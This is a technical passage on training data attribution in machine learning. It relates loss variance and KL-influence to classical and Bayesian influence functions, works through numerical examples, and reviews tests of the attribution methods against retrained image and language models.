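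In some of the experiments, giving low-resolution data more weight, or adding more of it, reduced accuracy. In most of their training runs, Frehr and colleagues gave low-resolution images less weight than high-resolution ones and lowered that weight further during training. When they weighted both equally, with 10% of CIFAR-10 at full resolution, the transformer's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 69.2%. On the skin-lesion images, low-resolution donations reduced the transformer's balanced accuracy when the receiving institution used more of its own data. When it used all of its own data, full-resolution donations steadily improved balanced accuracy. Frehr and colleagues attribute the decline to the combination of low resolution and a different mix of diagnoses at the other institutions.

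## How loss variance relates to training data attribution

*Training data attribution* traces a model's behaviour to its training examples, for instance by finding the documents that most affected a language model's answer. KL-influence measures how far one datapoint moves the whole posterior, while an attribution score usually measures a datapoint's effect on one chosen quantity, such as the loss on a test example. The score can be positive or negative because that quantity can rise or fall. KL-influence and attribution are closely related, because a datapoint's loss variance is the negative of its attribution score for its own loss.

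### The classical influence function

Influence functions use a derivative in place of retraining without each example. Suppose training finds weights θ* that minimise the total loss, and let the weight t of example i vary around 1. The gradient of the weighted total loss is zero at the minimum and must stay zero as t changes, so

$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dt} = 0,$$

where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Solving for dθ*/dt and applying the chain rule gives the influence of example i on an observable φ, which can be any quantity computed from the parameters:

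$$\mathrm{IF}(i, \varphi) = \frac{d\varphi(\theta^*)}{dt} = -\nabla\varphi^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i.$$

If φ is a test loss, a negative score means that giving the example more weight lowers the test loss.

This derivation needs a true minimum and an invertible Hessian, and neural networks usually have neither. The common remedy, damping, replaces H with H + λI. Mlodozeniec and colleagues justified influence functions without assuming a single best fit. They proved that under certain conditions, the derivative from unrolled differentiation, which follows SGD step by step, approaches the influence function over a long training run, even if the total loss isn't convex.

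### The Bayesian influence function

For a posterior, the natural quantity to differentiate is the average of φ over parameter draws. With case weight t on a datapoint with loss ℓ,

$$E_t[\varphi] = \frac{E_0[\varphi\,e^{-t\ell}]}{E_0[e^{-t\ell}]}, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}E_t[\varphi] = -E_t[\varphi\,\ell] + E_t[\varphi]\,E_t[\ell] = -\mathrm{Cov}_t[\ell, \varphi].$$

This negative covariance is the *Bayesian influence function* (BIF). It needs no Hessian, and one set of posterior draws gives the scores for every pair of example and observable. Kreer and colleagues evaluate it at t = 1, since their examples are already in the training data. For a new candidate, t is 0 and the draws come from the baseline posterior. (At temperature γ, the derivative is −Cov_t[ℓ, φ]/γ. The rest of this section takes γ = 1.)

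For the two-hypothesis coin at even odds, the losses of a head and a tail have a covariance of −0.108, so adding a tail should raise the average loss on heads by about 0.108. The actual rise is 0.101, from 0.458 to 0.559.

If the observable is the datapoint's own loss, the BIF becomes −Var_t[ℓ]. This is the datapoint's *self-influence*, the rate at which its average loss changes as its weight increases. KL-influence is thus about half the magnitude of the self-influence.

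Kreer and colleagues also show how the BIF relates to the classical formula. If the posterior is Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, the first term of the BIF's expansion is exactly the classical influence function. For self-influence, with g and A for the gradient and Hessian of the datapoint's loss, the first two terms give

$$\mathrm{Var}[\ell] \approx g^{\top}H^{-1}g + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{tr}\big(AH^{-1}AH^{-1}\big).$$

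In a regular model with plenty of data, the first term dominates unless g is close to zero, so the KL-influence is about ½gᵀH⁻¹g. The second term accounts for datapoints that narrow the posterior without moving the best fit. In linear regression with squared error, the two terms are 4s²r² and 2s⁴, where s² is again the prediction's variance and r is the gap between the mean prediction and the label. Their sum is exactly the loss variance.

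For a localised posterior, H + λI replaces H, and the leading term is the damped influence function. Software that computes damped influence functions can therefore also estimate loss variances without sampling, as long as the posterior is nearly Gaussian around the trained weights.

### Size and direction

A covariance can be no larger than the product of the two standard deviations (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

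$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}[\ell, \varphi]\big| \le \mathrm{sd}[\ell]\;\mathrm{sd}[\varphi].$$

For any observable with a posterior variance of one, the datapoint's first-order effect is therefore at most the standard deviation of its loss. Observables that are linear functions of ℓ reach this limit. Half the loss variance is half the square of the largest first-order effect the datapoint can have on any such observable.

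The variance does not indicate which observables change or in which direction. Suppose the loss on a test example has variance 0.0625 under the baseline, and consider three candidate datapoints:

| Datapoint | Loss variance | Covariance with test loss | Approximate KL-influence | First-order change in test loss | Normalised BIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.020 | −0.03 | −0.6 |
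| Q | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.020 | +0.03 | +0.6 |
| R | 0.0025 | +0.01 | 0.00125 | −0.01 | −0.8 |

P and Q shift the posterior equally far, but P makes the model better on the test example and Q makes it worse. Someone who selected training data by loss variance alone would have no reason to choose P over Q.

The last column is the *normalised BIF*, the negative correlation between the two losses. Kreer and colleagues use it for their visual comparisons because datapoints with high variance can dominate the raw covariances. Dividing by the standard deviations also removes the information about how far each datapoint moves the posterior. R has the strongest normalised score for the test example, but it lowers the test loss by only a third as much as P does.

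Classical influence functions have a similar normalised form. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, divides each score by the norm of the training example's gradient g so that examples with large gradients do not dominate. If the norm is √(gᵀH⁻¹g), this divides the score by the approximate standard deviation of the loss. In regression, g is proportional to the gap r, so the size of r cancels and only its sign remains. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) uses this independence from the label to explain why normalised scores pick out fewer outliers and mislabelled examples. Loss variance grows with r², so it picks out more of these examples.

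The Cauchy–Schwarz cap applies only to the first-order effect. For adding the datapoint with full weight, the same inequality gives

$$\big|E_1[\varphi] - E_0[\varphi]\big| \le \sqrt{V}\;\mathrm{sd}_0[\varphi],$$

where V is the chi-squared divergence that Montcho and Filippone use. Take the loss that is 0 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 5. Its standard deviation is 0.50, but √V is 5.9. Adding the datapoint raises the probability of the well-fitting parameter settings from 1% to 60%, which is a change of 5.9 baseline standard deviations.

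The KL divergence is also not a reliable stand-in for the change in a particular conclusion. In *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal*, Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues (2024) studied whether dropping a few observations could reverse a study's finding, such as the sign of a treatment effect. They know of no systematic way to connect the KL divergence to such conclusions, and they cite earlier work showing that it can mislead people who care about means or variances. They instead use posterior covariances with the quantity of interest.

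### Groups and duplicates

First-order effects on an observable φ add up, because the covariance of φ with a summed loss is the sum of its covariances with the separate losses. To find an influential group, one can therefore sort the observations by score and take those at the top, instead of refitting the model without each possible group. In one analysis by Nguyen and colleagues, with 16,560 observations, there were more than 10⁵⁴ ways to drop up to 0.1% of the data, and trying them all at a minute per refit would take about 10⁴⁸ years.

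Loss variances don't add in this way. As with two tails of the coin, two copies of any datapoint have four times the second-order KL-influence of one, and m copies have m² times. Neither this growth nor the additive one continues indefinitely in reality, because each copy leaves less for the next one to change. In linear regression with s² = 0.1 and r = 1, the additive score and the half-variance compare with the exact values as follows:

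| Copies added | Predicted move of the mean prediction | Actual move | Half the loss variance | Exact KL-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 21.0 | 7.1 |

With ten copies, the additive score implies that the mean prediction moves twice as far as the label, which is impossible in this model. The half-variance is about three times too high.

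A text is also a group, since its loss is the sum of the losses on its tokens (words or parts of words). Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each with a loss variance of 0.01. The text's loss variance is 1 if the token losses are uncorrelated, but 10.9 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. Comparisons of documents by loss variance therefore depend heavily on the documents' lengths and on how correlated their token losses are. Kreer and colleagues average the loss over tokens in their language-model retraining test, which removes much of the effect of length but no longer measures the influence of adding the whole text.

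### When the linear approximation fails

Statisticians use the same covariances to estimate how much a posterior mean would vary if someone had collected a different sample. The usual method is the *bootstrap*, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data. Giordano and Broderick (2024), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, avoid the refits by treating each resampled dataset as a change in case weights. If BIF_i is the influence of observation i on φ, then

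$$\text{variance of } E[\varphi] \text{ across samples} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathrm{BIF}_i - \overline{\mathrm{BIF}}\big)^2,$$

where the bar denotes the average over observations. *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators* (2023) describes this *Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife* as a combination of the classical jackknife and the formulas for local case sensitivity. If the observations come in clusters, such as pupils within schools, the cluster is the unit of resampling, and *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026) extends the method to that case.

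The linear approximation can be far faster than refitting the model. In their talk *Approximate data deletion and replication with the Bayesian influence function*, Giordano and Broderick (2024) give the example of a model that predicted the 2016 US presidential election from 361 polls. A single fit took about ten hours and 100 bootstrap refits took 51 days, while the linear approximation took seconds.

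How accurate it is depends on which parameters the data pin down. The change in E[φ] when one observation's weight moves from 1 to w is

$$-(w-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}[\ell, \varphi] + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2\,E_{\tilde w}\big[\bar\varphi\,\bar\ell^{\,2}\big],$$

where a bar over φ or ℓ now means that one has subtracted its posterior mean, and w̃ is some weight between 1 and w. If the number of parameters is fixed and the posterior narrows around one value, the first term is of order 1/N and the second is of order 1/N². The linear part then dominates as data accumulate, and Giordano and Broderick prove that the variance estimate becomes correct.

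Many Bayesian models, however, have *random effects*, such as a separate parameter for each polling day. Their number grows with the data, so each stays uncertain. An observation's loss depends on its own random effect, so the variation in ℓ no longer shrinks with N. Giordano and Broderick show that both terms are then of order 1/N, so more data does not make the effect of a case weight linear. This holds even if φ depends only on a shared parameter that the data determine precisely.

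In their simulations of counts with random effects, the jackknife variance was much too low when each group had few observations, and the bootstrap variance was too low by a smaller amount. With more observations per group, both improved and gave similar results, but some bias remained. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that their approximation for dropping groups of data was accurate for linear regression but less reliable for models with many random effects.

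The same problem affects loss variance. Suppose each observation is the sum of a shared mean, its own random offset with variance 1, and noise with variance 1. For an observation equal to the shared mean, the loss given the offset has a posterior variance of 0.125 however large the dataset is. Half of this variance estimates the KL divergence from removing the observation as 0.063. The exact divergence is 0.097, and the gap does not close with more data. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the change in the posterior for the observation's own offset.

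If we first average the likelihood over the offset, the loss depends only on the shared mean, and the variance of the loss does shrink towards zero. Both versions describe the same data and give the same posterior for the shared mean. Giordano and Broderick give an equivalent pair of count models and explain that the weight applies to a contribution to the log-likelihood rather than to a datapoint. Anyone who reports a loss variance for a model with hidden variables should therefore say which loss they used.

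### Tests against retrained networks

Kreer and colleagues compared the BIF with three approximations to classical influence functions:

- *EK-FAC* approximates the Hessian separately for each layer, as a product of two much smaller matrices that are cheap to invert.
- *TRAK* compresses the gradients by random projection and then reweights them to account for curvature.
- *GradSim* drops the Hessian and takes the dot product of two loss gradients.

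In the main test, an image classifier with about two million parameters was retrained 100 times on random subsets of the CIFAR-10 training images, and its loss on each of the 10,000 test images was recorded. Each attribution method predicted these losses by adding up its scores for the examples in each subset. The *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) is the average rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

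The BIF and EK-FAC performed about equally well, and both consistently beat TRAK and GradSim. The BIF did slightly better than EK-FAC on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, though the gap on larger datasets was within the margin of error. EK-FAC was around five times faster at this model size. Averaging TRAK over several trained networks might have improved its results, but Kreer and colleagues did not do this.

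The scores varied a lot between repeats of the whole experiment with different random seeds, while the BIF, EK-FAC and GradSim agreed with each other within each repeat. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of individual training examples. Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that the LDS also ignores changes in spread between training runs, because it only evaluates predicted changes in the mean.

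The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, on random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts:

| Method | LDS | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 | 0.125 |
| GradSim | 0.198 | 0.109 |
| BIF | 0.110 | 0.112 |

The BIF's 0.110 was also the best result from a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior and expect better samplers to close it. They may be right, but GradSim did nearly twice as well while ignoring curvature, so for now the BIF's sampled covariances are a poor choice for this task.

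Retraining the larger Pythia models would have taken too much compute, so Kreer and colleagues compared only the methods' computing requirements, not the accuracy of their scores. They scored 400 training texts against 18 queries on four GPUs. On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, which must first fit its approximate Hessian. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, the fitted matrices took up 41 GiB of disk space. But EK-FAC can reuse them, so it needs less compute than the BIF when there are enough queries.

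None of these experiments directly tests loss variance as a measure of influence. The LDS depends on covariances between training and test losses, and because it is a rank correlation, the overall scale of the scores doesn't affect it. A sampler that doubled every covariance would get the same LDS, even though every estimated KL-influence would also double. The doubling would cancel in a ratio of variances, but errors that differ between examples would not.

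The methods can even give opposite signs for the same influence. For a test photograph of a lemon, the BIF indicated that training images of oranges help an ImageNet classifier, while EK-FAC indicated that they hurt it. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be true at different levels of detail, since oranges can help a network recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell one fruit from another. Self-influence avoids this ambiguity because it is a variance, which cannot be negative.

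### Other measures of a datapoint's overall effect

Removing an example moves the best fit by about H⁻¹g, so the measure of Harutyunyan and colleagues, which adds noise with a fixed covariance Σ to the final weights, is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,H^{-1}g.$$

If Σ equals H⁻¹, the score is ½gᵀH⁻¹g, which is the leading term of half the loss variance. If Σ has equal variance in every direction, the score puts much more weight on flat directions than loss variance does. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the datapoint with its gradient along the flat direction has 100 times the loss variance of the other datapoint, but 10,000 times its score with this Σ.

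Mlodozeniec and colleagues compare whole distributions of a measurement, and Kreer and colleagues describe the BIF as the version of this approach for means, with a Gibbs posterior as the distribution over trained networks. The same draws also predict changes in spread, because differentiating the variance of φ in the case weight gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{Var}_t[\varphi] = -\mathrm{Cov}_t\big[\ell,\,(\varphi - E_t[\varphi])^2\big].$$

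When a regression label equals the mean prediction and s² = 0.1, this formula gives a 0.020 reduction in the variance of the prediction, compared with an actual reduction of 0.017. The BIF for the prediction itself is zero. Loss variance detects the datapoint's effect whether it shifts the mean or reduces uncertainty, but cannot distinguish between the two.

Tailor and colleagues concentrate on uncertainty about one prediction. They score a set of training examples by how much the entropy of the prediction at a chosen input would rise without them. To calculate this, they replace the network with a Gaussian process built from its gradients at the trained weights. For a Gaussian prediction, the rise in entropy is

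$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\text{variance without the examples}}{\text{variance with the examples}}.$$

If removing an example raises the variance from 0.10 to 0.12, the example gets a score of 0.09 nats. The variance in this model depends only on the inputs, so changing an example's label does not change its score. A mislabelled example can therefore have a very large loss variance but an ordinary score from Tailor and colleagues. Like KL-influence, their score for a single example is unsigned, but it concerns one prediction rather than the whole model.

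Tailor and colleagues score sets of examples jointly, so they can account for duplicates, whereas additive attribution scores count each copy in full. For large searches, they start from an empty set and repeatedly add the example that most reduces the variance at the chosen input. If the variance of the prediction for an example initially equals the variance of its label noise, a second copy reduces the variance at the chosen input by only a third as much as the first. With very noisy labels, the joint score is nearly additive, because each copy adds independent evidence about a prediction that is still uncertain.

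### Influence during training

An attribution score describes an example's effect around one posterior or one trained network, and the effect can differ at other stages of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, derive how it should change when a network switches from one kind of solution to another. Suppose the posterior puts probability π on one group of parameter settings, U, and 1 − π on another, V. The covariance between the losses of examples i and j is the average covariance within the groups plus

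$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(E_U[\ell_i] - E_V[\ell_i]\big)\,\big(E_U[\ell_j] - E_V[\ell_j]\big).$$

This extra term is largest when the posterior is evenly split, and it can be positive or negative.

Setting i = j in the same formula gives the loss variance, and the extra term is then never negative. If an example has a mean loss of 2 in one group and 0.5 in the other, this term adds 0.56 to its variance when the groups are equally probable, but only 0.02 when one group holds 99% of the probability. An example can therefore have a large loss variance while the network is learning the feature the example illustrates, and a small one afterwards.

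Lee and colleagues tested the theory on a small linear network that learned the attributes of animals and plants. The network first distinguished animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog lowered the loss on the sparrow, since both are animals. Later, when the network was learning to separate mammals from birds, training on the dog raised the loss on the sparrow. Retraining without individual examples produced the same pattern. Leaving out an example for only a short period did the most damage during the stage when its BIF peaked.

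They also followed Pythia language models through training. One group of tokens completed patterns that had appeared earlier in the same text. Models learn to continue such patterns through a mechanism called *induction*. The influence of these tokens on each other started to change after as few as 128 training steps, strengthened until about step 30,000, and then declined. Opening and closing brackets helped each other very early in training but soon began to interfere. In a separate small model, giving extra weight to repeated patterns sped up the learning of induction much more when the mechanism was beginning to form than earlier in training.

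Loss variances from different checkpoints are hard to compare directly, because the sampled posterior changes along with the network. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which uses the BIF to compare original and rewritten training responses, therefore avoids comparing absolute scores across checkpoints. It evaluates both versions of a response with the same parameter draws at each checkpoint. Similarly, one can compute the ratio of two loss variances from the same draws at each checkpoint and track how it changes during training.
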